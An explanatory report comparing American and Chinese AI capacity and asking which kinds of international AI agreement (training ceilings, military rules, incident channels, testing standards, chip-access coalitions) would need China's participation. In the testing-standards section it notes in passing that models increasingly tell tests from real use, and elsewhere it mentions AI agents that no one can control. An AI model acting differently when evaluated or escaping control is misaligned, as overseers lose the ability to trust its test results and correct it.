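# AI companies and development capacity in the United States and China, and whether an international AI agreement needs China

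## What is compared, and which agreements are at issue

The United States and China develop most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Other countries have capable laboratories, but *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres, puts these two far ahead. Researchers and governments have proposed several kinds of international agreement on AI. Some would stop companies from building systems too powerful to control, some would regulate the use of AI in war, and some would only require governments to warn each other when something goes wrong. People often conclude that none of these can apply internationally unless China joins, because China has so many AI companies and can build so much. Whether this follows depends on what one counts and which agreement one means.

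### Firms, inputs and outputs

The simplest comparison, counting firms, is also the hardest to interpret, because a three-person startup counts as much as Google. Each count includes the firms that its compiler classes as working mainly on AI, so the total depends on the compiler's definition. Other comparisons measure the inputs a country can use to build AI: chips and the data centres that house them, money, researchers and electricity. Others measure outputs, such as models, research papers, patents and products that people use.

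Each country leads on some of these measures and trails on others. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), credits the United States with 50 notable models released in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea, in third place, with 5. China publishes more AI papers, receives more citations and is granted more patents than the United States, although American patents have a higher impact. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

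These figures are consistent. A good paper may need only a few researchers and modest hardware, so a country with many engineers can produce many papers while its companies are short of the chips that a leading model needs. Who is ahead in AI therefore depends on what is measured, and an agreement that restricts chips raises a different question about China than an agreement about published research.

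Epoch AI, whose list Stanford uses, counts a model as notable if it meets at least one of these criteria: state-of-the-art performance, more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, historical significance, or a training cost above $1 million (or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is more). Staff can also add models at their discretion. The list is therefore selected by hand and does not include every model. An earlier version of the criteria, in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, set the citation threshold at 1,000, so totals from different years may not be comparable. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a joint Chinese-American model counts for both countries.

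### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. (Epoch AI uses the term more narrowly in its models dataset, for models that were among the top ten in training compute when they were released.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build frontier models.

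Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. Those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model on narrower material and reward good answers, which takes less computing but a lot of human labour. They then build the model into a product with filters and tools, release it, and continue to correct it while it is in use. Doing all this from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

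Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, became the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) in March 2023, and Epoch AI had found more than 30 such models by June 2025. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

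FLOP measure a job. To measure a stock of chips, analysts convert everything into the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the rule:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This conversion uses the chips' specifications on paper, and real performance can differ. In most of Epoch AI's estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is also roughly twice the bottom. That much uncertainty is tolerable when one country has several times the other's stock, but it would matter a good deal if the two stocks were close.

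The number of startups in a country is a poor measure of its ability to build a frontier model. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so a startup running sixteen of them at half that speed would need about two hundred years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Startups that build products on someone else's model don't need hardware for training and may do very well, but a thousand more of them would add almost nothing to a country's ability to train the next frontier model.

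Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, and academia produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and China's Alibaba 11. Chip ownership is more concentrated, with five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI is not among them. Because developers can use compute they don't own, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* counts use and ownership separately, and a government that wanted to monitor large training runs might have to watch the chips' owners as well as the developers. Chip manufacturing is more concentrated still, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

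Two practices make AI capability less dependent on chips. The first is distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it lets others follow more cheaply. The second is the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A country short of chips can therefore obtain strong models that it could not have trained, so an agreement that controls how models are trained may not control how they are used.

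### How a treaty reaches a company

Because treaties are agreements between states, OpenAI and Alibaba could promise to respect an AI treaty but could not become parties to it. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for treaties, a state must first consent by signature, ratification or another agreed method. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not make the state a party, but the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Once the treaty is in force for the state, the state must perform it in good faith across its entire territory and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

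The state then has to pass the obligation on to firms through domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model because it spells out this step. Article VII, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures*, requires each party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to pass criminal laws to that effect. (A legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties.) Each party must also name a national authority as a point of contact and report its measures to the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty.

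An AI treaty could copy this almost word for word. If states agreed to a ceiling on the size of training runs, each would pass a law against larger runs, and a company that broke it would face prosecution at home. The law would also cover foreign companies that trained their models in that country. Data centres abroad would be harder to cover. Article VII extends criminal law to what a country's nationals do elsewhere, but only for natural persons, which excludes companies. The drafters of an AI treaty would therefore have to decide what to do about a company that moved its training run to a country outside the agreement.

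Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not joined it unless that state expressly accepts them in writing. A treaty rule can also bind such states if it becomes customary international law, but that is unlikely for a new rule on AI. If China declined to join an agreement that capped AI training, it would have no duty to pass a law enforcing the cap, and a Chinese company that exceeded the cap while training a model in China would break no law. The same holds for the United States and American companies.

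An AI agreement can apply internationally without China, since any treaty between two other states is international and binds them both. One such treaty already exists. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026 to its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* does not list China as a party. People who say an international agreement needs China usually mean that an agreement without it would not achieve what its members want, and whether that is true depends on what those members want.

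### Four kinds of agreement

The most demanding proposals would limit the building of the most advanced models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one in full. Its authors write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This ceiling is low enough that it would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 of these chips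 would take around two years to reach the ceiling.

A ceiling need not be permanent, and it would not stop progress altogether. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines one that the NATO countries and China sign and then raise in steps as the risks come under control. Better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained under the ceiling. But the same 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a more capable and perhaps more dangerous model each year, so Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research.

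Limits of this sort require a country to give up something valuable while trusting its rivals to do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that states may refuse if they cannot check that rivals are complying, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Much of the technical literature is therefore about verification, or how parties check each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests reading its whole subject as the question of how the American and Chinese governments could each tell whether the other was keeping a bilateral deal.

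Rules on military use concern what armed forces do with AI, whatever the size of the model. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American and Chinese presidents reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Such rules apply to the state itself, so domestic company law matters less. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but it is hard to see how they would establish from outside whether an officer considered a target or merely pressed a button.

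An agreement on incident warnings requires much less. Each government promises to tell the other when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious trouble, and both keep a channel open for these warnings. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up such a channel in September 2026. The two official texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, differ mainly in that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". SI is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, whereas Scher and colleagues use "artificial superintelligence" to mean a future AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. A warning channel still depends on companies, because a government can pass on only what it knows, and the government may need a domestic law requiring developers to report incidents.

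Under common testing standards, countries would agree on which dangerous abilities to look for in a model before its release, how to test for them, and what to publish. At present the practice is largely voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. Because the science is unsettled, states could agree on a poor standard. But a group of countries that shared a decent one would get some benefit at home whether or not others adopted it, which is much less obvious for a ceiling on training.

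The question is which of these four agreements need China, meaning that they would fail at their purpose if China were a holdout, a state that stays outside an agreement and is not bound by it. A warning channel between Washington and Beijing cannot exist without Beijing, however many chips China has. Whether a ceiling on training needs China depends almost entirely on China's capacity, meaning how large a model Chinese companies could build, and how soon, while others kept to the ceiling.

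## The view that no AI agreement can work without China

The most careful proponents of this view worry about what a few large Chinese AI companies could do while everyone else held back, and say little about how many such companies there are. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, write in their notes that the "viability of any agreement" requires both the United States and China to join. After Britain invited China to its 2023 AI Safety Summit despite some objections, Horsfall argued in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that problems of this kind "simply cannot be solved unless there is buy-in from China".

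Some Chinese scholars and former officials say similar things. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reports on an event at the US Capitol in April 2026, where Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, said, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." Xue and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI-safety institute in Beijing, called for worldwide efforts to regulate AI and even to slow it down. In *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, Fu (2025), a former Chinese vice foreign minister, recalls telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt in Beijing in 2019 that people would manage to control AI if the two countries cooperated with each other and with everyone else. Fu added that the machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if the two countries stayed at odds and used AI against each other.

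China's government makes a different claim, based on fairness. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in September 2025 that every country, whatever its size or wealth, is entitled to take part in decisions about AI governance, which "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". An opinion piece in China Daily held in 2024 that China "must not be excluded" from setting global norms. In September 2026 a ministry spokesman quoted in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) welcomed talks with Washington but still wanted the United Nations to have the central role. The fairness argument would hold even if China had no chips, and it applies equally to every other country. It may be right, but it gives no reason to think that an agreement without China would fail.

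### From capacity to necessity

The argument that does give a reason has four premises:

- China is one of only two countries whose companies can build models near the frontier.
- No foreign law binds those companies inside China.
- A limit that binds only some builders moves the work to the others.
- Neither government will hold its own companies back unless the other does the same.

These premises support different conclusions, and some are much stronger than others.

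JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". The Economist estimates that the United States and China together have 90% of the world's frontier computing power, and infers that only they have real regulatory clout. The combined figure doesn't show China's share, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power is American. China is still hard to leave out, because its companies already train strong models with the share they have and no third country comes close. An agreement without China would therefore omit the only other large builder, though how much harm that would do is a separate question.

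The legal premise is the most secure of the four, since a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it. The draft by Scher and colleagues follows this rule by having each party promise not to permit oversized training runs by anyone "within its jurisdiction". So only Beijing can make such a run illegal in Shanghai, though other governments can make it slower or more expensive, for instance by refusing to sell the chips. *Op-Ed* (2026) summarises a New York Times article in which Sebastian Mallaby argues that if the United States can't stop China's advances, it should work with Beijing. Mallaby thinks it can't, partly because Chinese firms get around the chip controls by renting data-centre capacity abroad. Someone who thinks the controls work can accept the legal premise and still reject the conclusion.

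This view depends mostly on the claim that work moves to whoever is still allowed to do it. The simplest way for this to happen is for the runner-up to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company drew level. From then on, the Chinese company would have to advance the frontier itself, with no newer American models to learn from, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how much time the remaining work on superintelligence would need. A pause might therefore gain more than six months.

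A follower doesn't need to match the leader's hardware either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, as algorithms improve. Suppose a holdout can afford only 1/k of the FLOP that went into some leading model. At that rate it could train an equally capable model after

t = ln k ÷ ln 3 years

A tenfold disadvantage (k = 10) therefore lasts a little over two years. It would probably last longer during a pause, because the threefold rate comes from a period when American companies were improving algorithms as fast as they could, and the rate would presumably fall if they stopped.

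Work can also move with people and firms, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, describes in a reply to critics of the draft. A company inside the agreement might quietly send its research to a country outside it. A few researchers might emigrate, which matters because few people can advance frontier AI. Firms outside could undercut those that pay the costs of compliance, and firms in undecided countries would lobby their governments to stay out. MIRI adds that under partial adoption the most careful developers slow down while the reckless ones carry on, so a partial limit could be worse than none. This reasoning applies only to dangers that cross borders, however. Fixing badly tested software that unfairly rejects job applicants in Ohio helps those applicants even if similar software in Chengdu goes unfixed.

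The reciprocity premise is about whether governments would sign at all. According to The Economist, each government fears that slowing down would let the other get ahead. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Wall Street Journal in April 2026, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." Donald Trump agreed to a warning channel with China in September, but *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If the American government thinks this way, the United States would not join a limit on training without China, and the limit would then not cover most of the world's AI compute.

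This is a fact about attitudes rather than a legal rule, though, and attitudes can change. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a technology that could overpower its security forces. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international ban. Countries that joined would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter outsiders. The plan does not require China to sign. A government that came to believe its own laboratories were the danger would have a reason to stop them without waiting for China, although it would still have to worry about Chinese laboratories.

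### How much each agreement depends on China

All four premises apply to a ceiling on training. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which governs by consensus, and either country can veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. Without China, the United States would be the council's only initial member. The larger permitted training runs also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the site.

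This shows that the drafters consider China essential, but it is not independent evidence that they are right, because they could have designed the agreement differently. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a global moratorium and took some of its principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The better reason for thinking a ceiling needs China applies if the ceiling is meant to prevent superintelligence rather than delay it. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. A treaty meant to limit how many countries have a weapon can fail four times and still be worth having. But they compare the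 danger from a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, so for them a ban that fails once has failed completely. By that standard any capable holdout would defeat the ban, and China is the most capable potential holdout. Someone who only wanted time for safety research might think six months well worth having, and for that purpose China's absence would make the agreement less valuable but not pointless.

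Military rules also depend heavily on China, but for a different reason. An officer who must review every target is slower than software that needs no review, so an army that requires review could lose to one that doesn't. Whether rival armies follow the same rule therefore matters far more than the size of their countries' AI industries. The rule would need China's participation just as much if China bought all its military software abroad, and it needs Russia's for the same reason.

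Some military commitments are worth making alone. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would control nuclear warheads. A government that leaves launch decisions to humans reduces the chance that its software starts a war by mistake, even if its rival doesn't do the same.

Any warning channel between two countries needs both of them, so Beijing's necessary role in a channel with Washington proves little about whether other AI agreements need China. Capacity does affect how useful the channel is, because a country that runs many powerful systems has more incidents to report. According to The Express Tribune, Bessent has suggested that the talks could later cover responses to autonomous AI agents that no one can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. A wider warning network without China would still work among its members,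 but they would get no warning from Beijing when something went wrong in China.

The argument is weakest for testing standards. The Economist describes two ways the United States and China could converge on safety without formally agreeing to share test results. They could write their rules in parallel. Karson Elmgren, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that officials who have read the same technical papers may well arrive at reasonable measures separately. Or they could adopt common tests and keep the results to themselves. Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, notes that it is hard to tell data for monitoring safety from information important to AI development. Withholding results could ease fears of leaking such information. A group of countries without China could likewise agree on tests and require them for every model sold in their markets, including Chinese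 ones.

Their standard would have one serious gap, because countries outside China could not require Chinese developers to test models before release. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so other countries could download and test them after release, but nobody could recall them. The Economist reports that the documents accompanying DeepSeek's V4, from April 2026, omitted safeguards common in American laboratories. China's participation would make a testing standard much better. *China's vision for global AI governance*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a stronger claim, that global governance cannot succeed "if every country builds an entirely separate rulebook". The centre is worried about conflicting standards and duplicated compliance costs. That is a good argument for compatible rules, but two governments could have compatible rules without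 signing anything.

### Why China's signature would not be enough

A condition is necessary if an agreement fails without it, and sufficient if the agreement succeeds whenever it holds. People easily confuse the two. Taken literally, Fu's remark that humanity will find a way if the two countries cooperate with everyone else is a claim of sufficiency. Scher and colleagues at MIRI claim only necessity. They expect that the next closest developer would undermine a deal between the United States and China that wasn't enforced elsewhere, "likely in a couple of years".

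A ceiling would also need cooperation from places that train few leading models. MIRI names Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Including Taiwan would be awkward in any treaty that China joins, because Beijing regards it as part of China. Scher and colleagues propose copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

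Similarly, a government that won't restrain its companies unless the other government does may still refuse an offer of mutual restraint, or sign an agreement and then not comply. Tong Zhao, of the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have left officials wary of any deal that might lock China into second place. They could see a ceiling that froze both countries at their current levels as such a deal.

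MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes building up to an agreement with China gradually. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking AI hardware at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits on training and jointly test ways to check compliance, and other countries would join the resulting agreement. The warning channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the new dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow AI development.

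Every premise of the argument that an AI agreement needs China also applies to the United States. American companies build frontier models, Chinese law cannot stop them from doing so in the United States, a limit on Alibaba alone would leave OpenAI and Google free to continue, and the American government is no more willing to stop alone than the Chinese government is. The argument from capacity is stronger for the United States than for China. If only American companies paused, the frontier would stand still until a Chinese company reached it, whereas a pause by Chinese companies alone would not slow the frontier, because the leading companies would still be working. So anyone who says that an AI treaty is impossible without China should say the same of the United States, whose president is openly reluctant to add guardrails.

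### Countries that might become holdouts later

If an AI agreement needs China because China can build near-frontier models, it will also need any other country that learns to build them. An agreement between the United States and China might only postpone the problem. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates plan to invest more than £100 billion in AI, and compares such middle powers to the countries that developed their own nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

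Scher and colleagues reply that a coalition including both the United States and China could attract nearly everyone else, since few countries can risk falling out with both. Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and pay a smaller share of the monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and get no advanced chips, and their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and help neutralise its large chip clusters before leaving. As a last resort, the draft permits narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

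Algorithmic progress makes a holdout harder to contain every year. If the threefold annual improvement continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²² after a little over eight years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that many operations in around a week. Chip controls could not contain a holdout indefinitely under those conditions, so the reply depends on the draft's research restrictions to slow algorithmic progress.

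MIRI also cites North Korea as an example of how the world deals with states that pursue dangerous technology. But the sanctions MIRI describes were a response to nuclear weapons North Korea had already developed, so the example is a discouraging precedent for a ban that must never fail. MIRI's argument about hardware is more convincing. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined the agreement, MIRI thinks outsiders would find it "virtually impossible" to make leading AI chips.

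That reply works against the Gulf states, but it assumes China has already joined. China is trying to build its own version of every step of the chip supply chain, although MIRI describes its progress as slow. It is also much harder to pressure than a smaller holdout. JPMorganChase observes that the United States has been reluctant to retaliate against China while American industry depends on Chinese critical minerals.

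## The view that a coalition led by the United States can set the rules first

Chinese AI companies still depend on foreign chips and chipmaking machines. Supporters of a coalition-first strategy want the United States and its allies to use that dependence as leverage instead of waiting for China to agree to rules. The coalition would agree on rules, share chips with countries that follow them, and leave China to join later or fall further behind.

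The best argument for starting with allies is that they could begin now, while an agreement with China might take years or never come. Starting small might also make a wider agreement more likely. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out that an agreement among a few states gives them something to fall back on if wider talks fail. A government that expects the others to go ahead anyway gains little by stalling. The proposal is not aimed at China and calls for input from every UN member, but it describes the mechanisms that a coalition would need.

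### From scarce inputs to shared rules

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies such as Nvidia design them, mostly with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. TSMC makes them in Taiwan on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and American firms such as Applied Materials. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and three companies in South Korea and the United States supply nearly all of it. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2026 that China had virtually no domestic supply of this memory. Because many of these suppliers are foreign, the United States can't carry out the strategy alone.

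The allies would first agree on rules, for example that developers must test powerful models before release. They would then make access to chips, rented computing and their markets depend on following those rules. Beijing would gain by joining as long as

A > C

where A is what this access adds to what China can get without it, and C is what obeying the rules would cost the Chinese government, in control and status as well as money. A falls as Chinese chip factories improve, and C rises with every demand the coalition adds.

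### The entente

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, gave the strategy its best-known form in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips and block or delay its adversaries' supply. The coalition would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining rivals would eventually do better to take the same deal than to compete.

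In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, Amodei argued that export controls would largely decide whether only the United States and its allies had the most powerful models or China had them too. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called blocking sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China perhaps the most important single step available. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes that coalition members also coordinate mandatory tests for dangerous models, defend one another and spread AI's economic benefits. The coalition would begin with democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

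Beijing would find one of those standards very hard to accept. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and Amodei describes China's government as an autocracy that operates a high-tech surveillance state. The standard would therefore require the Chinese leadership to give up a way of governing, a much larger concession than agreeing only to test models for help with biological weapons. Amodei accepts that some regimes may never join, and thinks the coalition could then contain and outcompete them. That may be sound policy, but it would not oblige Chinese developers to test their models.

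Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the plan. Yao and Guo argue in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that mandatory testing would burden smaller developers more than Anthropic, which already pays for such tests. Chip controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues explain how countries could enforce the rules through trade. A new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. (Scher and colleagues would ban runs of this size.) Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries.

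The organisation could also make enforcing these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government that punishes a violator usually loses some trade, so each government hopes that another will do it. Under this condition, a government that did not enforce the restrictions would risk losing its own certificate.

Aviation already works a bit like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines. The United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short, and China and the European Union have related policies. But China belongs to the agency and writes its standards into Chinese law, so the example shows that restricting access to markets can enforce a rule, but not that outsiders can impose one on a country as large as China.

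AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, which has to land somewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The import rule would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer could not tell by looking at a toaster whether a Chinese factory had used an uncertified model to design it. Banning everything from factories that might use such models would stop much of the world's trade with China. A narrower ban on Chinese AI services would be easier to enforce, but it would give Beijing less reason to comply.

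In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects to Amodei's plan because checking compliance requires access to the places where the risks are, and because countries that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to accept them. Ryan prefers the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its drafters designed for rivals as well as friends.

The treaty's history is more favourable to the coalition view than Ryan suggests, since China joined only in 1992, more than two decades after the treaty took effect. But the treaty let China keep its nuclear weapons, so it gave up little by joining. An AI coalition that wanted China to join late would probably have to offer similarly mild terms. Ryan's point about checking is harder to answer, because chip controls can limit what Chinese developers can build but don't let anyone see what they are building.

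### What Washington has built so far

The United States already leads a coalition on AI, but it focuses on supply chains. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with eleven signatory states, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, called it "a coalition for the AI age" in testimony to Congress, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that by mid-2026 the coalition had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

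The coalition's members have not agreed on safety rules of the kind Amodei wants. In June 2026, 35 economies signed a statement on AI opportunity. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) describes its approach as pro-growth policy rather than restrictions. In November, the United States, India and eight other countries promised to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). That declaration provides for five working groups and, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

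Congress, meanwhile, is working on denial. On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate released drafts of the annual defence bill that contain the text of three export-control bills, which Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act*, summarises:

- The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. The rules would expire after five years.
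- The AI Overwatch Act would order the Commerce Department to refuse licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to companies in China and other "countries of concern".
- The Chip Security Act would give the department a year to start demanding proof that buyers abroad had not smuggled their chips onward, for instance through audits or location checks.

None of the measures in Stan's summary would let China regain access by adopting safety rules. The House committee also recommends a SCALE Act, which would let China import better chips only once it could make comparable ones at scale, whatever its companies did about safety. This is almost the reverse of conditional access, because China could buy the chips only when it needed them least. These measures might preserve an American lead, but they would give Beijing no reason to change how it regulates AI.

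### Whether denial makes China independent

Cutting off China's supplies may speed up its efforts to replace them. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they could legally buy, as they tried to build their own. ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the MATCH Act could backfire and provoke retaliation.

The House committee replies that Beijing set out to build its own technology in 2015, before the main chip controls existed, and that thorough controls work. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest features, out of China, and China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. The controls on ASML's older machines were looser, and China's share of their sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Chinese factories have since upgraded some of these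 machines to keep producing 7-nanometre chips, which are one step less advanced than 5-nanometre chips.

These cases suggest that a complete ban on something very hard to copy can work for years, while a partial ban gives China time to stock up. They don't show how long a complete ban would remain effective. A Chinese chipmaker whose customers can't buy from Nvidia has a protected market, and its sales pay for better factories. The committee may be right that Beijing would have pursued independence anyway, but controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided.

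### How long a lead has to last

The coalition's lead must last until it has agreed on rules and China has felt the disadvantages of staying out. Amodei argued in January 2026 that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. If that period comes later, China may have its own frontier chips by then. The gap in models is also much smaller than the gap in chips, at months rather than years.

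Denying China chips also has diminishing returns. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, each further tenfold cut in China's relative compute gains the coalition only about two years, and less if Chinese companies can learn from American models by distillation.

The members would also have to decide what the lead is for. China would catch up if they slowed down to test their models, but they would gain no extra time for safety if they kept racing. Amodei thinks a leader might become hard to catch because each generation of AI can help design the next, in which case even a short lead could become permanent. The MIT physicist Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI that outperforms people at everything, so winning the race would not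 give the coalition control of the result. Someone who agrees with Tegmark would want the coalition to stop at some point, and would then need China to stop too.

### Whether the allies would hold together

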